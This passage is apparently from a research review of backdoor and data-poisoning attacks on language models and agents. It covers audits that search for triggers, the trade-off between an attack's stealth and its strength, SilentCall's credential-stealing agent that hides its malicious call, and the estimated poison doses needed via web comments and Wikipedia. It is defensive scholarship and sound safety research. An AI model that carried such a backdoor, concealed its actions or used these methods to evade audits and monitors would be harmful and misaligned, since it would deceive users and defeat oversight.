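Hughes and colleagues gave their auditor the model's weights but not its training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training. They also assumed that the auditor knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests. Without that knowledge, they argue, the search is hopeless, because every language model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For instance, a request to reply in Spanish reliably makes a model switch to Spanish.

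Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample to Hughes and colleagues' argument, since it looks for traces of the poisoned training data rather than for a known target behaviour. They restrict the argument to backdoors that leave no trace until the trigger appears, and admit that this makes it almost true by definition. In practice, the disagreement is over how many real backdoors would meet that condition.

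An auditor who knows the target behaviour can try many candidate triggers and see which ones produce it. Hughes and colleagues tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In most models, the planted trigger was among the more effective candidates, but many other tokens also made the model comply with harmful requests. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The scan showed that these models were abnormal but did not identify the token the attacker had chosen.

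Two methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This recovery rate doesn't show how often the method would report a trigger in a clean model.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be the full paper on this benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues reached a similar result with triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They knew the harmful action and tried to find the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

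Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which is unlikely to exist when the poison was already in the pretraining data.

### Switching off a backdoor without finding it

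A user who can't find a backdoor might still try to disable it. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights is not in itself a sign of a backdoor.

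The team tried activation steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. This technique pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. One direction came from six general questions that Anthropic had used to build a probe for catching models with hidden harmful behaviour. A probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity.

Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, an important control because almost any strong steering can disrupt a backdoor by disrupting the whole model. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could avoid using that trigger.

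The experiment tested whether the direction could disable a backdoor, not whether a probe could detect one. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Tests of poisoned models carry the same risk, since a model can still pick the right letter after its writing has got worse.

### Stealth against a named detector

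Whether an attack is stealthy depends on the detector. A person who reads a small random sample is very unlikely to find gibberish documents, but a filter that scores every document for perplexity would probably catch them. A poisoned web page that an honest developer declares will always pass Seddik and colleagues' check, but a simple search for repeated phrases might find it. Anyone claiming stealth therefore needs to name the detector, what it had access to and its false-positive rate.

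It also matters whether the attacker prepared for that detector. Layek and colleagues required their attacks to meet a perplexity limit before testing them against a perplexity filter, which is a harder test for the filter than poison written without it in mind. Hughes and colleagues went further and trained some of their models to match a clean model's internal activity on poisoned examples. A detector that compares internal activity could do well on ordinary backdoors and still miss these, so its detection rate on ordinary backdoors would be a poor guide to how well it catches an attacker who knows how it works.

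## Does a stealthier attack have to be a weaker one?

Stealth depends on the detector, so an attacker may have to give up strength to avoid one detector but none to avoid another. To find out which detectors involve this trade-off, experiments must measure strength and stealth in the same models.

### Plotting strength against detection

To measure the trade-off, researchers train a set of models that differ only in the attack, for example in the number of poisoned examples or how those examples are written. They keep the base model, clean data, training settings and detector the same. They then plot each model's attack success rate (ASR) against its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

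An audit gives only a yes or no for each model, so researchers can instead plot its suspicion score and draw a line at the score that 1% of clean models exceed.

Here are four invented attacks:

| Attack | ASR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 45% |
| D | 50% | 5% |

No attacker would choose C, because B is both stronger and harder to detect. A, B and D form the frontier, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on both measures. Moving from A to B reduces strength by only 5 points and detection by 50, while moving from B to D reduces strength by 40 points and detection by only 25. If one attack were both the strongest and the hardest to detect, the frontier would be a single point, and there would be no trade-off among the attacks tested.

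Comparing just two attacks reveals little about the frontier between stealth and strength. A clumsy attack can be both weak and conspicuous, so a better one may beat it on both measures even when the best attacks still involve a trade-off. Chance also makes the frontier look better for the attacker than it is, because some models reach it only through a lucky training run. Researchers can correct for this by retraining the models on the frontier with new random seeds.

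### From 0 to 50 poisoned examples

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) came close to measuring such a curve. Lelle trained LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (attempts to hijack a chatbot with planted instructions). The poisoned examples were injections with a trigger phrase in front, labelled as harmless. Lelle added up to 50 of them to 546 clean examples and trained every adapter for 200 steps.

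| Poisoned examples | ASR | Standard deviation between seeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | one seed | 95.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% | one seed | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1.7% | one seed | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points | 96.3% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | one seed | 95.7% |
| 50 | 100% | one seed | 94.8% |

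The backdoor went from almost useless to fully reliable as the number of poisoned examples rose from 10 to 25, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The clean adapter labelled 111 of the 116 test prompts correctly and the one with 50 poisoned examples labelled 110 correctly, so the standard test would have given no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Each ASR is measured on the same 60 injections, so a single prompt changes it by 1.7 percentage points. By the Wilson interval, the true rate could be as high as 9% for the adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples and as low as 94% for the one trained with 25. In the middle of the range, the differences between training runs matter more than this uncertainty. Lelle attributes them to which examples happened to receive the trigger, but each seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't show which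 of these was responsible.

The trigger phrase had a small effect even without poisoning. The clean adapter missed 8.3% of injections without the phrase and 1.7% with it. The adapter with 25 poisoned examples missed 8.3% without the phrase and 100% with it. The effect of the backdoor was therefore (100 − 8.3) − (1.7 − 8.3), or about 98 percentage points.

### What the audits caught

Lelle's behavioural detector puts about 20 candidate phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and records how often the adapter classifies the injections as harmless. It checks whether one phrase works much better than the rest, or whether the average across all of them is high. Lelle calibrated it on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, which had 15 to 24 poisoned examples each.

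The detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters when some candidate triggers on its list shared the real trigger's most distinctive word, even if the exact trigger wasn't listed. It caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure, when no candidate shared that word. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and the attack worked about 30% to 55% of the time on average in that range. An adapter with only 5 poisoned examples looked just like a clean one, but it had no working backdoor.

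So an attacker could sometimes escape this audit by accepting a weaker backdoor. This is partly because the detector finds a backdoor by setting it off with phrases that resemble the trigger, and a stronger backdoor gives a stronger signal.

A more precise backdoor can evade detection without being weak. Lelle repeated the attack with a longer trigger made of common words, and 25 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 79%. Small variations of the phrase still triggered the backdoor, but unrelated phrases did not. The detector's gap measure failed completely when the list contained no close match to the trigger. This backdoor was stronger than the weak ones that had escaped detection, but weaker than the original trigger at the same dose.

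An attacker can't fully control how precise a backdoor will be. When Lelle used the original poisoned data on a small Llama model, two of the three adapters learned to react mainly to the trigger's first word, which is a common word. Almost any phrase that began with it made them pass 84% to 90% of injections as harmless. A user could easily trigger such a backdoor by accident.

Lelle's other detector uses only the weights. It measures the size of the adapter's change to each of the model's 196 weight matrices and how much that size varies between them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variation was greater in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. It was also above the clean range in the adapters with 3 and 5 poisoned examples, whose ASR was zero. Using fewer poisoned examples therefore did not hide the attack from this detector, even when there were too few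 for the attack to work.

On a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the attack was both stronger and harder for the weight detector to catch. It needed less poison, with an average ASR of 85% at 10 poisoned examples and 96% at 15, yet only 8 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored above the highest clean one on the weight detector. Random differences between seeds affected the weights more than the poison did. The behavioural detector still flagged all six of the poisoned adapters from this model that Lelle tested with it.

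Lelle reports these results at a false-positive rate of zero, but the method guarantees that figure because each threshold is the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter that differed from them only by chance would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four, so the expected false-positive rate is about 20%. Lowering it to 1% with the same method would require 99 clean adapters.

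### A window for the attacker

In Lelle's experiment, even the largest dose was less than a tenth of the training data. *SilentCall* covers a much wider range of doses. Its attacker trains and publishes an agent that handles ordinary requests correctly until the date in its system message reaches a chosen year. The agent then adds a tool call that sends the user's credentials to the attacker.

The team trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000.

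Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

There was also an upper limit on the dose. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, most of the installed backdoors also fired on ordinary requests. The table groups the installed backdoors by the amount of benign data:

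| Benign examples | Installed backdoors | Of these, fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts | Median rate of untriggered firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The attacker therefore needs at least about 1,000 poisoned examples, but no more than the number of benign ones. This is impossible with 795 benign examples, since any dose large enough to work reliably also reveals the backdoor. With 3,181, the attacker can use any dose from about 1,000 to 3,181. More benign data makes the attacker's job easier here because the model learns from it when to behave normally.

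The edge of the window isn't sharp. Of the 36 installed backdoors with at least as many benign as poisoned examples, 5 fired too often without the trigger, while 7 of the 27 with more poisoned than benign examples did not. Every run went through its data twice, so runs with more benign examples trained for longer. The sweep can't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the extra training.

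Within the window, the attacker had to give up little strength for stealth. The main poisoned models, trained on 3,181 examples of each kind, made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. Their replies never mentioned the call when the team used the most predictable output setting, whereas an unpoisoned model shown the same call and its result mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models had learned not to mention the call because the replies in their training data came unchanged from the benign conversations, and this did not weaken the attack.

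### How defenders caught SilentCall

The team tried four ways of detecting the main models, but not the models from the sweep, so the results don't show how detection changes with the dose. One way, comparing scores on safety and factuality benchmarks, failed to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. The other three worked:

- A monitor that checks each tool call before it runs caught all 3,181 malicious calls and wrongly blocked 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate ones. The malicious calls were all the same command in different conversations, so the test says little about other commands.
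- Sampling with much more randomness than usual made the poisoned models produce the call on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger. A clean model never did so in 12,000 attempts. The researchers could recognise the call because they had planted it, which a defender could not rely on.
- The poisoned models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as those of a clean model trained with the same recipe. A defender would need to know the recipe and train that clean model.

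An extra stage of reinforcement learning made the models slightly harder to catch by random sampling. In one version, the rate of untriggered calls at the highest randomness fell from 3.0% to 2.1% in the smaller model and from 4.1% to 3.8% in the larger one. This didn't lower the attack success rate. However, all the poisoned models were still well above the 0.5% threshold that the team used to flag a model, so the added stealth didn't keep them from being flagged.

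Monitoring actions does create a trade-off, because an attack that fires more often gives the monitor more chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor catches half of all malicious calls, and the agent meets the trigger in 10 requests. A backdoor that always fires would have about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of escaping notice, while one that fires 10% of the time would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). An attacker who needs only one success might prefer the weaker backdoor. However, Lelle points out that an unreliable backdoor could also attract attention, because someone may investigate the odd behaviour.

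### Too much poison can damage normal performance

Two other studies found that large doses can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that answer questions using documents retrieved from a private collection, so that a trigger made the models leak those documents in disguised form. The team varied the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples from 1% to 100%. Most of the gain in attack success came by 20% to 40%, and normal performance declined at higher rates, most clearly at 80% and 100%. At 40%, the ASR ranged from 58% to 100% across the main models and tasks, and scores for normal answers were within 0.03 of clean models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

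The study also compared ways of leaking the documents. Copying them word for word worked well but was easy to spot, while paraphrasing them worked much less well. The disguised form came within 3 percentage points of word-for-word copying on average, and three detectors lowered its attack success rate by at most 10 points. This form seems to avoid the trade-off between strength and stealth.

But one of the detectors made the older attacks look worse than they were. It flagged any answer whose similarity to the retrieved documents exceeded 0.5, and the team used the same cut-off to decide whether an attack had succeeded. So the detector was bound to catch every successful copy or paraphrase, and the ASR of both attacks fell to exactly zero. Code for similar purposes tends to look alike, so by the same measure the detector would also flag 40% to 44% of a clean model's answers on the coding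 task, which is too many false alarms for most companies to use it.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm's starting position as the trigger in models that control the arm. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough for an ASR above 90%, and higher poisoning rates began to harm normal performance. Even 10% seems to have reduced it slightly. They tested five models on five real tasks, and in 24 of the 25 combinations the poisoned model completed fewer ordinary tasks than the clean one. The average drop across all 25 was 1.6 percentage points.

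A larger change in the starting position is easier for the model to learn but looks less natural. Guo and colleagues searched for small changes that still worked and found some with success rates of around 90%. They judged stealth mainly from photographs of the arm, so the study doesn't show how often an inspector would notice the change. Two of the three defences they tested work on images, so they could not have detected the arm's position.

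In both studies, poison beyond a moderate dose added little or no strength to the attack and made the model worse. An attacker who knows this would stop at the moderate dose. An attacker without access to the training run would have a harder time finding that dose, because they can't test the result.

### Correct labels and wrong ones

Image classifiers are the clearest historical example of attackers losing strength by hiding their poison. In early attacks such as the one on stop signs, the poisoned images had visibly wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easy such images were to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the least plausible labels, according to the classifier, were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would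 contain fewer than one on average.

An attacker can avoid such a check by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. When the team tried this, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class had an ASR above 50%. When a model can recognise a bird from its shape, training does little to make it associate a mark in the corner with the label "bird".

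Turner and colleagues made the attack work again by altering the pictures so that their normal features were less useful and the model had to rely on the trigger. The pictures still looked correctly labelled after small alterations, but large ones made them look wrong. The attacker therefore still had to balance strength against stealth, though the trade-off was much more favorable than before.

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), attacks with correctly labelled poison generally need a higher poison rate than those with mislabelled poison and still succeed less often. Wan and colleagues also found mislabelled examples more effective when they poisoned language models during instruction tuning. But *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that mislabelled poison is often the easiest kind for data filters to detect.

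However, keeping labels correct weakens newer attacks less than it weakened older ones. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set, with every label correct, and can make a model assign images from any class to the target class. The attacker needs only some representative images of that class, whereas earlier attacks with correct labels relied on knowing the whole training set. A trade-off measured with existing attacks may therefore not hold for later ones.

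Chatbots have no class labels, but a poisoned answer can still look suspicious. Tan and colleagues used a single word of agreement as poison, which worked in 60% to 80% of triggered cases on Llama models. Souly and colleagues used openly harmful answers, which worked more often (96% in one model). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests, but it is consistent with the image results.

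### When the less conspicuous poison is stronger

The main counterexample is the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which poison written as ordinary prose was usually much stronger than the more conspicuous chat transcripts.

The prose may have been stronger because it states a general rule, while the transcripts show a pattern in one chat format. The developer's chat format was different from any in the poison, so a rule was more likely to carry over than a pattern. If so, the lack of chat formatting made the prose both stronger and less conspicuous.

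Hu and colleagues argue that the prose is harder to defend against because it contains no chat template for a filter to look for. They give no measured detection rate to support this, and the argument applies only to filters that look for chat templates. Another kind of filter might find the poison in either format by searching for web addresses that appear in a suspicious number of unrelated documents, because the attacker's command always fetches a script from the same address.

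The comparison also involves only two designs. It shows that an attacker would do better with the prose, just as attack B is a better choice than attack C in the invented example. It doesn't show whether making the prose even less conspicuous, for example by mentioning the command less openly, would weaken the backdoor. Testing that would require several versions of the prose, all at the same dose and run through the same filters.

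### Why a model can learn both behaviours

Theory helps explain why a strong backdoor needn't affect ordinary behaviour. A backdoored model must behave normally on ordinary inputs and show the target behaviour on triggered ones. If the trigger almost never appears in ordinary data, these requirements apply to different inputs and don't conflict, so a sufficiently flexible model can meet both.

A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose it gives each input *x* the score *w* · *x*, where *w* is its list of weights, and decides the class by whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose also that there is a direction *u* in which ordinary inputs never vary, so that *u* · *x* = 0 for all of them, and that the original weights make no use of it. The trigger is a small step of size *ε* in that direction. If poisoning changes the weights from *w* to *w* + *cu*, with *u* of length 1, the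 scores become

- for an ordinary input: *w* · *x*, exactly as before
- for a triggered input: *w* · *x* + *cε*.

The poison has no effect on ordinary inputs, but with a large enough *c* it can change the class of any triggered input. In this model there is no trade-off between backdoor strength and normal accuracy.

A fainter trigger requires a larger change in the weights. To change the score by an amount *m* with a trigger of size *ε*, the weights must change by *c* = *m*/*ε*, so halving the trigger's size doubles the necessary change. A larger change might be easier to detect by examining the weights, and training that discourages large weights might keep the model from learning the trigger at all. This could be one reason very subtle triggers sometimes fail, though real networks are far more complicated.

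Manoj and Blum (2021) generalized this idea for classifiers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They call a model's spare capacity for such behaviour its memorization capacity, and showed that backdoor attacks can't succeed on some learning problems because the model has no such capacity. Under certain assumptions, they also showed, finding the poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to training an accurate model that resists the backdoor, so a defender can't easily avoid the detection problem by looking for a more robust training method.

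Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, calculated limits on how well a poisoned model can do on clean and triggered inputs. These limits depend on the share of training data that is poisoned and on the size and direction of the trigger. The most effective triggers lie in directions where ordinary data vary very little, and even a trigger too small for people to notice can work there. When triggered inputs look more like ordinary ones, the attacker has to give up some attack strength or some accuracy on clean inputs.

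These theories describe what a model can learn, but training doesn't always produce it. The *SilentCall* models that fired on ordinary requests could have learned to fire only on the trigger, since the same model did so when trained on more benign data. Hu and colleagues' results are also hard to explain with these theories, because an everyday file path was a much stronger trigger than a string that never occurs in normal text. The theories also don't imply that a backdoor with no effect on ordinary behaviour will escape an audit of the weights.

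### Which trade-offs the evidence supports

The evidence for a trade-off is weakest when stealth means leaving the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. At moderate doses, attackers have repeatedly achieved high success rates with little or no loss on standard tests, as the theory predicts for rare triggers. Ordinary performance suffers when the dose is too high or there is too little clean data, but attackers gain almost nothing from going that far.

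The evidence for a trade-off is better when an auditor can set off the backdoor with phrases similar to the trigger or watch what an agent does, because a stronger attack gives both methods more to detect. Lelle's precise trigger shows that an attacker can partly evade the first method. No one has shown a consistent relationship between stealth and strength for detectors that examine the weights.

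Hiding the poison in the training data has often made attacks weaker, as when the poisoned examples had correct labels or the film reviews avoided the title. But better-designed attacks have recovered much of the lost strength, and Hu and colleagues' prose was less conspicuous than their transcripts and had a stronger effect. A defender who finds well-hidden poison therefore has no good reason to assume its effect will be weak.

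## How far do sandbox results carry over to real training?

Almost every experiment described so far began with the poison already in the training set. An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web can't be sure it will get there. A crawler (a program that copies web pages) has to collect the page, another program has to extract the text, and the text has to pass the developer's filters.

### From a web comment to a training set

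Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often poison would reach pretraining data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They studied public discussion interfaces, such as comment sections and forums, where people can add text to pages they don't own. They assumed an attacker who can't see the developer's data or code and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, but can post automatically on a very large number of sites.

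Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment appears in the extracted text) × P(page survives filtering).

For the first, the team looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many open training sets. For the other two, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of pages, without posting anything on live websites. Each poisoned comment was a question and answer, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

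| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, and removing duplicate documents afterward made no difference. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%.

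The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often than poisoned ones, at 7.2%. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve survival.

In the same analysis, the team ruled out advertisements as a route for poisoning. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even with a crawler that ran the scripts, they found no text written by advertisers.

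### How many comments would an attacker need?

Dividing the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment by the unrounded rate of 0.134% gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try:

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages.

Graf and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to target between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only 3.4% of them, or about 6,300. Each comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus (71.9% × 5.5%). If the filters let through 0.5% of pages instead of 5.5%, the attacker would have to post about 70,000 comments.

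The true number is probably higher than 6,300. The sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts. It also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which Graf and colleagues acknowledge could make their figure too high. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% let people post without an account.

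The target of 250 may also be wrong for comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas these comments have about 50 each. Their documents also taught the model to write gibberish, while the survival rates come from fluent English. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to post roughly 210,000. By the same arithmetic, matching the 100 million poisoned tokens in Hu and colleagues' main agent experiment would require posting about 50 million comments.

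Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, and text that repeated a prompt word for word survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove nearly all the gibberish poison on which the figure of 250 is based. The trigger in the main test was a meaningless string, which a rewriting model is likely to remove. An everyday trigger, such as a file path, might survive more often.

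### Would the comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues tested the effect on models separately, by putting the poison directly into the training data. The poison praised one company over a competitor and used no trigger. They pretrained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, including the poison, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company. The table shows the increase over a clean model in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of companies, for two poison rates measured as a share of tokens.

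| Model size | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the lower poisoning rate had more effect on larger models. But larger models also trained on more text, so at the same rate the largest was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest on about 26,000. The stronger effect may come from the amount of poison rather than the size of the model.

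Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models. Each score is based on only 20 new comparisons per pair of companies, so the remaining two or three points could easily be chance. Poison without labels marking the question and answer is harder to filter, but the largest model trained on it ended 0.3 points below the clean one. The experiment shows that such text can bias a pretrained model, but gives little evidence that the bias would reach users of a finished chatbot.

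### The earlier estimate for Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues made a comparable estimate in 2023 for Wikipedia, where the attacker has to make an edit just before the snapshot. From past snapshots, they could usually predict when the next one would copy an article to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about the true copy times, they assumed that an attacker could make an edit within an hour of the copy on average. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than an hour. In a more detailed calculation that also accounted for edits made too late, they found that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot.

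At a rate of 6.5%, 250 poisoned articles would take about 3,850 edits. The team based the estimate on edit histories, without changing anything on the site. They expect bans and edit limits to keep a real attacker from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia, although an attacker who kept trying the same article would have a better chance of poisoning it. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

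Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% to argue that their poison rate of 0.1% was practical. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, so an attacker could control up to

6.5% × 4.3% ≈ 0.28%

of that data (they give 0.27%). This is a ceiling, since it would require trying to replace the whole text of every English article. It also depends heavily on the corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, which would lower the ceiling to about 0.004% of documents. Shares of documents and shares of text aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that 0.27% is a poor guide to newer corpora. The 6.5% also covers only the snapshot and not any filtering afterwards.

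### Poisoned data for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a poisoned post-training dataset doesn't have to wait for a crawler to collect it, because developers can download it and train on it directly. In their November 2026 report for Microsoft, Minnich and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a similar route, in which an attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Developers also train agents on recordings of a stronger model using live websites, so an attacker could influence the data by changing what appears on those sites.

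Laboratory results should carry over better to poisoned datasets that developers download than to poisoned text on the open web. In the fine-tuning experiments, a few dozen to a few thousand examples were enough to poison a model, and a developer who uses a downloaded dataset unchanged trains on exactly what the attacker wrote. The main uncertainty is how many developers use downloaded datasets without checking them.

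The defences depend on what the attacker supplied. Malware scanning can catch harmful code in a downloaded model's files, but finding a backdoor that the model has learned takes a tool such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner. According to AI News, the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after a warning is to discard that model.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour, but frontier agents can identify the unusual edits. Poisoned training data can change many weights slightly, so this result doesn't show that the same agents would find a backdoor planted through data.

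Limiting an agent's permissions works regardless of how a backdoor got into its model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them, whatever its weights contain. He recommends controls outside the model and backups that the agent can't alter.

### How production training differs

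Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used models with up to 4 billion. Even Gaperon's largest model, with 24 billion, is small compared with leading commercial models. For backdoors, the evidence tends to suggest that the experiments understate the danger, because the agent backdoor survived better in larger models and Zhang and colleagues' prompt-repeating backdoor worked better in them. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship with size for their other attacks, and the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' study survived fine-tuning less well in larger models.

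The effect of training length is harder to judge. Souly and colleagues' main comparison used about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often go far beyond this because a small model with more training is cheaper to run than a large one. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model would train on 26 trillion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would contain 0.0000016% of those tokens. A fourfold change in the amount of text made little difference to the attack, but this would be a hundredfold increase. Gaperon's largest model trained on roughly 80 tokens per parameter and still learned its backdoors, though from 25,600 poisoned samples each. Longer training could weaken a backdoor or make the model capable enough to learn a more complicated one, so the evidence doesn't indicate whether sandbox results overestimate or underestimate the threat to longer training runs.

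Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller set of carefully selected text and then do far more post-training than these experiments included. The experiments therefore probably overstate the danger of poison on ordinary web pages, since clean training tended to weaken backdoors and a page of comments is unlikely to be selected. Poison in a trusted source could have a stronger effect in real training. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, so a model might train on a bad edit several times.

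The target behaviours are also simpler than most attackers would want. The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish were too few to plant Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, so experiments with simple behaviours probably overstate how easily an outsider could plant a useful one. The trigger can be more subtle, at least in fine-tuning. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the models repaired code correctly everywhere but added an extra line when the file paths and coding style showed that the code came from the Linux kernel. But the extra line was harmless and always the same, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that require planning.

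An agent can also attempt an attack and fail. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, counts how often the agent issues the malicious call, whether or not it works, because a malformed call may achieve nothing. Studies that count only the call may overstate the damage.

We know least about how the large laboratories choose and clean their data. Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline, and a commercial one could be stricter or collect more comments. The rewriting results suggest that experiments with gibberish or meaningless triggers overstate the danger wherever developers rewrite their data. The evidence doesn't show whether experiments with fluent false claims overstate or understate it.

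### Do the experiments understate or overstate the danger?

The strongest reason to think sandbox results understate the risk to real training is that training sets keep growing while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes. Attackers can also succeed with less control over the data than early experiments gave them. Previous work poisoned image models trained on 3 million pictures and let the attacker change the captions. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a dataset more than 100 times as large, replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy and leaving the captions alone. The model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Experiments also usually test one route of attack, while a real attacker can try several at once.

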